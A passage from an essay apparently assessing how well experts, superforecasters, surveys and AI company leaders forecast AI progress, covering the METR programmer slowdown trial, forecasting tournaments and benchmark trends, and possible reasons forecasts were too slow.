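| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured, February–June 2025 | +19% | 71 minutes |
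| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% | 49 minutes |
| Measured from August 2025, new recruits | −4% | 58 minutes |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. The outside experts' forecasts were reasonable, since two earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, and one task, writing a very basic web server, probably resembled many examples in the models' training data.

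The programmers came closer than the outsiders but still got the direction wrong. They were otherwise decent judges of their own work, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times for jobs done with AI. After months of using the tools, they still believed they had saved 20% of their time. A specialist's report of how much AI helps can therefore be wrong by about 40 percentage points, even when the specialist has just done the work.

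Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. The trial is therefore weak evidence about beginners or small new projects.

The optimists were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but within a year they were probably right about the direction of the effect. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Both groups were faster with AI on average, although the margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the programmers who benefited most were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held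 back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people.

The gain has become hard to measure. ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) reports that technical workers in a March 2026 METR survey said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The first trial gives good reason to discount such answers. Epoch AI looked at the code that programmers contributed to OpenAI's Codex project and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced what would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews data from 22,000 programmers that also show individual gains, but code review time, bugs and incidents grew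 several times faster.

### Data, checking and institutions

Specialists in protein structure had a public archive that paired sequences with shapes, and weather forecasters had four decades of reanalysis. Fields in which AI did less well often had plenty of data, but of the wrong kind. One genomics model in Xu and colleagues' comparison trained on 20.5 trillion letters of human DNA from the 1000 Genomes Project and scored 0.625. A model of the same size that trained on less than 1% as much DNA, from many species, scored 0.700. Human genomes are nearly identical, so a model may learn little more from a thousand of them than from a few. CT scans are plentiful, but the developers of one 2026 model suspect that too few have matching reports.

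Checking is the obstacle that radiologists share with programmers. Suppose a job takes time *d* by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes *c*, and the answer is usable with probability *a*. If a bad answer means doing the job by hand after all, the expected time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *a*)*d*

which is less than *d* only when *c* is less than *ad*. If 44% of answers are usable, AI saves time on a one-hour job only if asking and checking take less than about 26 minutes. In mathematics a proof checker makes *c* tiny, so AI is worth using even when it nearly always fails. A radiologist who has to look at the whole scan to confirm that the AI missed nothing has a *c* almost as large as *d*, and saves nothing however good the AI is. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists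 down, since somebody must follow up every false alarm. Jha compares such tools to backseat drivers and would rather they took the wheel (MedicalBrief). The novices in the virology trial had a worse problem, because they often could not check the advice at all.

A better model raises *a*, but often only an institution can lower *c*, by deciding that a person no longer needs to check everything. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, tested a similar change. One radiologist supported by AI replaced the two who normally read each mammogram. This cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what the readers had missed, were no more common than with two readers, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 (HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening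 Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026)). A radiologist remained responsible for the result, so the change did not require new liability rules. Whether it leads to fewer radiologists depends on whether health services use the time saved to cut costs or to read more scans.

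## Tournaments and surveys that scored the experts

Hinton's advice about radiologists became famous because it was so wrong, which makes it a poor guide to how wrong experts usually are. Researchers can measure this more fairly by asking many people the same questions in advance and scoring every answer. Several groups have done this for AI, but the experts in their studies are mostly AI researchers, economists and policy specialists, so we can only occasionally learn anything about field specialists from the results.

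### The first surprises

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers are the oldest of these studies. The 352 people who answered in 2016 predicted events too early about as often as too late. Kelsey Piper, who helped write a 2023 review of AI forecasts, notes that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

Grace repeated the survey six years later, in 2022, and the median milestone was only three years closer. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060. Then ChatGPT came out, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were also bad at predicting the order of the milestones. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual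 order at 0.1 to 0.2. Within about three months, ChatGPT met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted AI scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school math competitions. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

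Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that experts underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did, but for 2021 the evidence is Steinhardt's own forecast, and Piper found no others by AI researchers. His forecasts a year later were much better. The July 2023 scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, where the 50th would match his median exactly. The forecasters in his follow-up contest again predicted scores that were too low.

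### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that produced the Olympiad forecasts was much larger. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups, and then debated in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

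By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI achieved. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
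| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three test scores, these are probably the chances that AI would score at least as high as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster would give such outcomes 50% on average, so the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly an error. The superforecasters' estimates were much too low on every question, even though the tournament began around the time MATH scores reached 50% and Steinhardt's contest had shown how wrong forecasters could be.

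On questions about AI, "domain experts" meant AI specialists. Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Institute, defines the term this way for the questions about AI risk, which about 30 of these specialists answered. Nobody asked mathematicians about MATH, or doctors and lawyers about the medical and legal questions in MMLU, so the average of 24.6% is not evidence about specialists in those fields. It does suggest that people who knew AI underestimated it less than good general forecasters did.

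The climate questions are a better test of field specialists, because the domain experts who answered them worked on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On both questions, the experts overestimated new technology in their own field by more than the superforecasters did. This is weak evidence against the idea that specialists are generally too cautious, because the tournament had only nine climate experts.

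The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which may help explain why the two groups scored almost the same overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about as far as the 3rd percentile is from the 50th.

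Individual participants, however, did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule.

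AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Forecasts on Metaculus have beaten Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials. According to Alexander, they beat it by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The difference may instead be due to Metaculus asking harder questions about AI.

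The tournament was also meant to test whether good arguments change minds. On long-run threats, they mostly did not. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. Discussion may have made the experts' forecasts of AI training costs less accurate. Both groups' final forecasts for the most expensive training run in 2030 were only $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the article that Piper helped write pointed out, citing the tournament's report, that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after the discussion. The article predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. The question stays open until 2030, but $180 million looks far too low given how much OpenAI and Anthropic now earn.

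### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute began monthly surveys of a new panel in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues chose experts policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far less time than participants in the 2022 tournament spent. Todd calls his own forecasts for the panel "rushed".

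Most of these experts are not specialists on most of the questions, but the economists are specialists on those about work or growth. The economists did not systematically expect smaller effects than the computer scientists did, as they should have if specialists tended to doubt that AI would change their own field. Across all the questions about progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

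Individuals disagreed far more than groups. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in the forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. In the usual notation, for an outcome *Y* and an expert *i* chosen at random, this is

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *i*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *i*])

The first term made up 49% of the total and the second 51%, so someone who consults a single expert will see only about half of the panel's uncertainty, measured as variance.

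The panel's programming forecasts were too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

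One reader of the Institute's article objected that 33% meant only five problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. The objection has some merit, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five of 15 problems about one time in six. The question also counted the best result on any quarter's set of problems, so one easy set could decide the outcome. But 53% would be eight out of 15, which is much harder to explain by luck.

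In another survey, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a task AI could manage. METR measures the length of a programming task by how long a human expert needs for it, and then fits a curve to each model's success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task length *t*, the success rate is

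*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *s* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h*/4^(1/*k*), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1. The panel forecast the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). This was still slightly below the experts' forecast, so it did not by itself prove them wrong. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this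 was on track.

By then superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. In both 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Most people changed their rating by a point or less while the panel's benchmark forecasts were proving much too low. About 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

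### A disputed question about 2030

The panel's most quoted result is also its least reliable. Murphy and colleagues described three possible states of AI in 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress. They first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid one. But they had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, looking back at the end of 2030, so the 23% is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability.

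Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *q*, and thinks that a share *a* of the panel would choose the rapid description if it were right and a share *b* if it were wrong. The expected share is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it doesn't, the expected share of the panel reporting rapid progress is 27%, nearly three times the probability the expert believes. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if the whole panel would recognise rapid progress when it happened and nobody would see it when it didn't. At least one respondent later admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

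When critics pointed this out, the Institute corrected its wording. It defended the question itself by arguing that a vote can be counted in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about how fast progress was. Critics also objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and robots able to load the dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less had no lower option. The Institute replied that people could still choose the slow description as the closest match, and that some respondents thought AI had already got that far. Neither objection affects the benchmark forecasts, which have numerical answers.

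### Forecasts for 2025 by people who follow AI

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked its readers and followers to make predictions for the coming year, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. The 421 respondents were mostly enthusiasts. While 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, four in five of them had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column of the table covers the minority of respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

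| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
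| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. The medians were too low on cybersecurity and computer use and too high on fixing software. These forecasts were much better than those of the 2022 tournament or the later panel, though forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting 2030.

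Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.39).

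The respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI and so put the three companies' revenue rate at the end of that year at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But the median respondent also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 when it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the correct starting point, the expected growth would have given only about $22 billion.

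As a group, respondents underestimated one effect of AI on the world but overestimated its effect on public opinion. They expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, and some expected more than 5% because of lost jobs or fears about safety.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would go from "medium" to "high" in rating the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did so. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating how much models help non-experts, but OpenAI's judgement of its own models settled the question. The Active Site trial, which measured beginners' work directly, found no clear benefit from that year's models.

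Forecasters who scored very well one year could still underestimate progress the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, published new predictions on 14 January 2026. By February, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

### Todd's scorecard and the company leaders

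In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's choice of questions favours this conclusion, because he concentrates on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI did unusually well. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by this time. More questions of that kind would have improved their scores. The underestimate was also smaller for use at work, where most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%.

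Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or later, and Todd was writing in October, so, as with Grace's 2022 survey, they could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach a yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July, so that forecast was already too low. Todd's own median of $225 billion may turn out too high, but in October it was too early to tell.

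Still, these problems are too small to explain the errors on benchmarks. Within weeks of the survey, AI reached the LiveCodeBench Pro score that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030, so that forecast was poor whichever date is used to grade it.

Conclusions about company leaders' accuracy are much less certain, because they did not answer a fixed set of questions and the result depends on which remarks a reviewer picks. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A strict reviewer would count this as a miss, but a lenient one might leave it out as too vague. Murphy and colleagues describe the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. Leaders also know about models the public has not seen, which should help their short-term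 predictions, but they sell the product they are making predictions about.

Even Todd's rule of thumb implies a larger error than it seems to. If a leader predicts an event in six months and it takes 18, the delay is only a year, but the event took three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held for longer predictions, an event expected in five years would take 15.

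## Why the forecasts were too slow

Specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters have all made forecasts about AI that were too slow, so an explanation has to apply to people with very different training. It also has to allow for the forecasts that were too fast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed AlQuraishi, protein biologist | 2018: average score of about 85 in four years | About 85 on the hardest proteins in two | Too slow | Written, but conditional and without a probability |
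| Dueben and Bauer, weather scientists | 2018: learned models would struggle beyond a few days | They matched the best physical model from 2022 | Too slow | Written, without a date or probability |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024: even chance by 2054 that AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | September 2026 | Too slow | Survey |
| Daniel Litt, mathematician | March 2025: under 25% chance of top-journal papers by AI alone by 2030 | He conceded in August 2026 | Too slow | Bet |
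| Biology and biosecurity specialists | Months before April 2025: AI matches a top virology team after 2030 | April 2025 | Too slow | Survey |
| Superforecasters | February 2026: AI passes them on ForecastBench in 2028 | About level by July 2026, though some dispute it | Probably too slow | Survey |
| Jean-Rémi King, brain researcher at Meta | 2025: no path from his decoder to a product | None so far | None yet | Remark |
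| 17 virologists | 2025: 40% of beginners with AI finish three laboratory tasks | 5.2% | Too fast | Survey |
| 16 programmers | 2025: AI cuts their working time by 24% | It added 19% | Too fast | A forecast for every task |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 2016: stop training radiologists | 10% more American radiologists in ten years | Too fast | Public remark |

The forecasts that proved too slow were all about something a computer produces, such as a structure, a proof or a test answer, while those that proved too fast were about people's work. This pattern is more informative than the number of errors in each direction, because the cases are not a random sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five of them. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold had come true,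 and the other four, including Hinton's and a prediction that AI would write 90% of code, were too fast. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so we would expect many of them to be too fast, just as we would expect astonished specialists to have made forecasts that were too slow.

### Anchoring

People who estimate a number often start from a figure they already have and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

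On this view, specialists judge AI progress by starting from their own field's past pace. A meteorologist who has seen forecasts gain one day of range per decade might expect somewhat faster progress after a breakthrough but still underestimate it. AlQuraishi's forecast seems to fit this pattern, since he took AlphaFold's arrival into account and still allowed twice as long for the next step as it took.

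The wheel experiment doesn't show that experts do this. Most of its participants knew little about what they were guessing, and the number on the wheel was irrelevant, whereas a field's past progress is real evidence that it would be foolish to ignore. Anchoring can also make a forecast either too slow or too fast, so it is a weak explanation unless we know which figure the forecaster started from. Hinton, for example, might have anchored on the rapid progress of image recognition, which would explain why his forecast was too fast.

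Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the problem of forecasting growth. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, or the same product written in descending order. The median guesses were 512 and 2,250, respectively, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated. When something grows by multiplication, its early steps give a poor idea of how large it will become. Scientists have much longer than five seconds to make a forecast, so the result may not apply as strongly to them.

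A few forecasters recorded their starting points. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains a forecast of the longest programming tasks that AI could complete half the time. In January 2026 the figure was about five hours. It had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder and reached about 12 hours. At that pace the figure would double every two months. But the measurement was very uncertain (the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours), so the true improvement could have been tiny.

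In early 2025, Todd also had to choose between a slower long-run trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. This is direct evidence that anchoring on the past pace made forecasts too slow. But Cotra and Todd follow AI for a living, and they anchored on AI's own past. Nobody has shown as clearly that virologists or mathematicians anchored on the past pace of their own fields.

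### S-shaped curves

A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the problems are too hard for nearly every model, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest problems are left. Someone who draws a straight line through the slow early part will expect too little. A common alternative is the logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds rises steadily with time *t*:

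ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past results. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, so the two improvements are about the same size on this scale. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.23. Todd says he did not fully appreciate this when he made his first forecasts.

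FrontierMath seems to be a clear example of how a straight-line forecast can be too slow. The best score was 2% near the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through these points rises by 38.7 percentage points a year and reaches 68% by September 2026. A logistic curve through the same points reaches 89% by then, as the log-odds rise from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025 and to 2.08 by September. The actual score was 94%.

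But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to about 24% in late December 2024. From that starting point, the straight line gives 52% and the logistic curve gives 54%. The choice of starting point therefore matters more than the choice of curve, even though the two starting points are only weeks apart.

The scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If models had never received credit for a flawed problem, the highest possible score on the original version would have been 172 out of 300, or 57.3%. That assumption is probably too strict, since a model might sometimes have given the expected answer anyway, but dividing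 the old scores by 0.573 gives a rough adjustment.

| Score near the end of 2024 | Straight line | Logistic curve | Straight line, adjusted | Logistic curve, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 89% | 118% | 98% |
| 24% | 52% | 54% | 91% | 85% |

After the adjustment, the straight line from the lower starting point gives an impossible score, but the one from the higher starting point comes closer to 94% than the logistic curve does. We therefore can't tell from FrontierMath which curve forecasters should have used.

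The expert panel's error is also partly excusable given the correction, because the panel predicted 75% by 2030 on a test where 75% may have been impossible. Even Epoch AI had underestimated how many problems were flawed, first putting the share at 7%, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. That article estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, however often they tried. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably flawed. The panel's forecast was still too slow. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on the uncorrected main set, close to the 55% that the panel had expected for 2027.

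Forecasters could not have predicted some gains by extrapolating from past scores. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to just 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* says this led many people to expect years of slow progress. Then o3 scored 76% in December 2024. It used a new method, in which developers train a model to reason at length before it answers. A forecaster would have needed to know about this method to predict the jump.

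Forecasters who think about S-shaped curves can also go wrong. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon be nearly solved, but the median forecast was too high. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI considers the highest possible average. The respondents' largest underestimate was on Cybench, the cybersecurity test. Epoch AI reviewed their reasons and found that many had just said the test looked hard, without extending a trend. Ignoring the trend may therefore be a more common mistake than misreading the curve.

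### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the researcher Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. In chess, many researchers wanted programs to use the concepts strong players use, but the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because adding human knowledge helps in the short run and satisfies the researcher, but holds back progress later.

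If Sutton is right, specialists will tend to underestimate the pace of progress because they assume AI must first master their theory, when it can succeed without it. Before the results came in, the organisers of the protein contest wrote that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics, and Schultz and colleagues wrote that they expected weather networks to need physical constraints. Litt made a similar mistake when he assumed AI would need most of the skills mathematicians use.

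The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that modern image-recognition networks contain a good deal of human design. For example, people built them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this from data. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that learning from data works well only where there is enough of it, and that human knowledge remains important elsewhere.

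The cases support both critics. AlphaFold 2 has geometry built into its design and uses an evolutionary signal that biologists discovered. The weather models learned from a reanalysis that a physical model helped produce. In genomics, small networks designed to detect local patterns beat foundation models trained on vastly more data. The protein and weather specialists overestimated how much theory the final system would need, but their fields' theory had gone into the data.

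We therefore have direct evidence that specialists held this belief and that it was wrong about accuracy. We have less evidence that it made their forecasts too slow, because neither group said when it expected AI to succeed.

### Knowing the obstacles

A specialist can list many more things that might go wrong than an outsider can. This could matter because people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees of a given size, such as two or eight, could be formed from ten candidates. The answer is 45 for both sizes, since every choice of two leaves out eight. But the median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, apparently because small committees are easier to picture. They suggested that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous for the same reason, if someone describes enough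 vivid difficulties.

Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of success by multiplying the odds of overcoming each obstacle on a long list. Litt named five things that might keep AI from doing research. If each had a 75% chance of being solved in time, and all five were necessary and independent, the chance of success would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. This is just below the 25% limit his bet implied, though he didn't say he had calculated it this way. The result is too low if one advance removes several obstacles at once, or if AI can get around some of them. Litt later concluded that both had happened to some degree.

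Psychological research on how well experts predict beginners' performance points in the opposite direction. According to the consulting website Think Insights, the original research on the "curse of expertise" found that experts underestimate how many mistakes novices will make. People don't seem to notice that their knowledge is a handicap. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants valued information that made them worse at predicting how uninformed people would do, even when it cost them money.

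Tullis and Feder (2022) concluded that learners lose the clues that would tell them how hard something is for other people. This differs from the usual explanation, that experts cannot set aside what they know. As participants learned a set of facts, their own experience became a poorer guide to what novices would know, and they relied on it less. Making them rely on it even less did not improve their estimates.

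This research implies that specialists would overestimate AI if they thought of it as a kind of novice. It fits the virologists well, since they greatly overrated beginners working without AI, but it does not explain why anyone expected AI to do badly on a written test.

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting is also less relevant than people often assume. According to the essay *Expert trap*, Tetlock collected over 80,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years, both in and outside their specialities, and found that deep knowledge did not make forecasts more accurate. This is a good reason not to trust a forecast just because a specialist made it. But inaccurate forecasts aren't necessarily too slow, and these were about politics. It is plausible that knowing the obstacles makes specialists' forecasts too slow, but there is little direct evidence for this.

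### Out-of-date models

Many forecasters misjudged what AI could already do. The virology survey is the clearest case, because models had been outperforming virologists for months before anyone could confirm it. Weather scientists had drawn conclusions from networks that were much too simple. In the AI Digest survey, the organisers took several weeks to update the starting score for SWE-bench Verified, and some respondents based their forecasts on 55% when o3 had already reached about 72%.

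The effect of old information is easy to calculate when progress is steady. If an ability doubles every *D* months, a forecaster whose information is *d* months old will underestimate it by a factor of

2^(*d*/*D*)

If AI capability doubles every six months, someone who last tried a model six months ago will forecast half the actual level. They will predict each milestone six months too late, whether it arrives next year or in 2040. Old information can therefore explain an error of several months in a short-term forecast, but not why AI researchers chose 2054 or why the virology survey was off by more than five years. Those forecasters must also have expected AI to improve slowly from the level they thought it had reached.

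Current information did not prevent every error either. Cotra started from the latest measurement, but within weeks thought the forecast was too low. The people who used the old SWE-bench score did not pull the median forecast below the actual result. There is direct evidence that outdated information caused some errors, but it explains only part of the longest ones.

### Money and computing power

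Virologists and mathematicians have little reason to follow data centre construction. According to *The Epoch Brief*, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold in two years. In early 2026, investment in AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of US economic output. A mathematician who pictured one person questioning a chatbot would not have expected OpenAI to spend at least $10 million on a single problem, as it did on Navier–Stokes.

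This is a reasonable explanation, but nobody seems to have asked field specialists what they expected to happen to computing power. AI experts have answered such questions, with mixed results. In the 2022 tournament, they and the superforecasters greatly underestimated what companies would spend on training. In late 2025, however, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030, well within the range the International Energy Agency had projected. The panel therefore expected rapid construction, but in the same survey it still badly underestimated progress on hard programming problems. A data centre's power capacity is, however, only a rough guide to the computing available for training.

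The explanation also doesn't fit every field. The first successful weather models needed far less computing power to train than large language models do. Decades of shared data and companies willing to commit strong engineering teams probably mattered more.

### Reputation and livelihood

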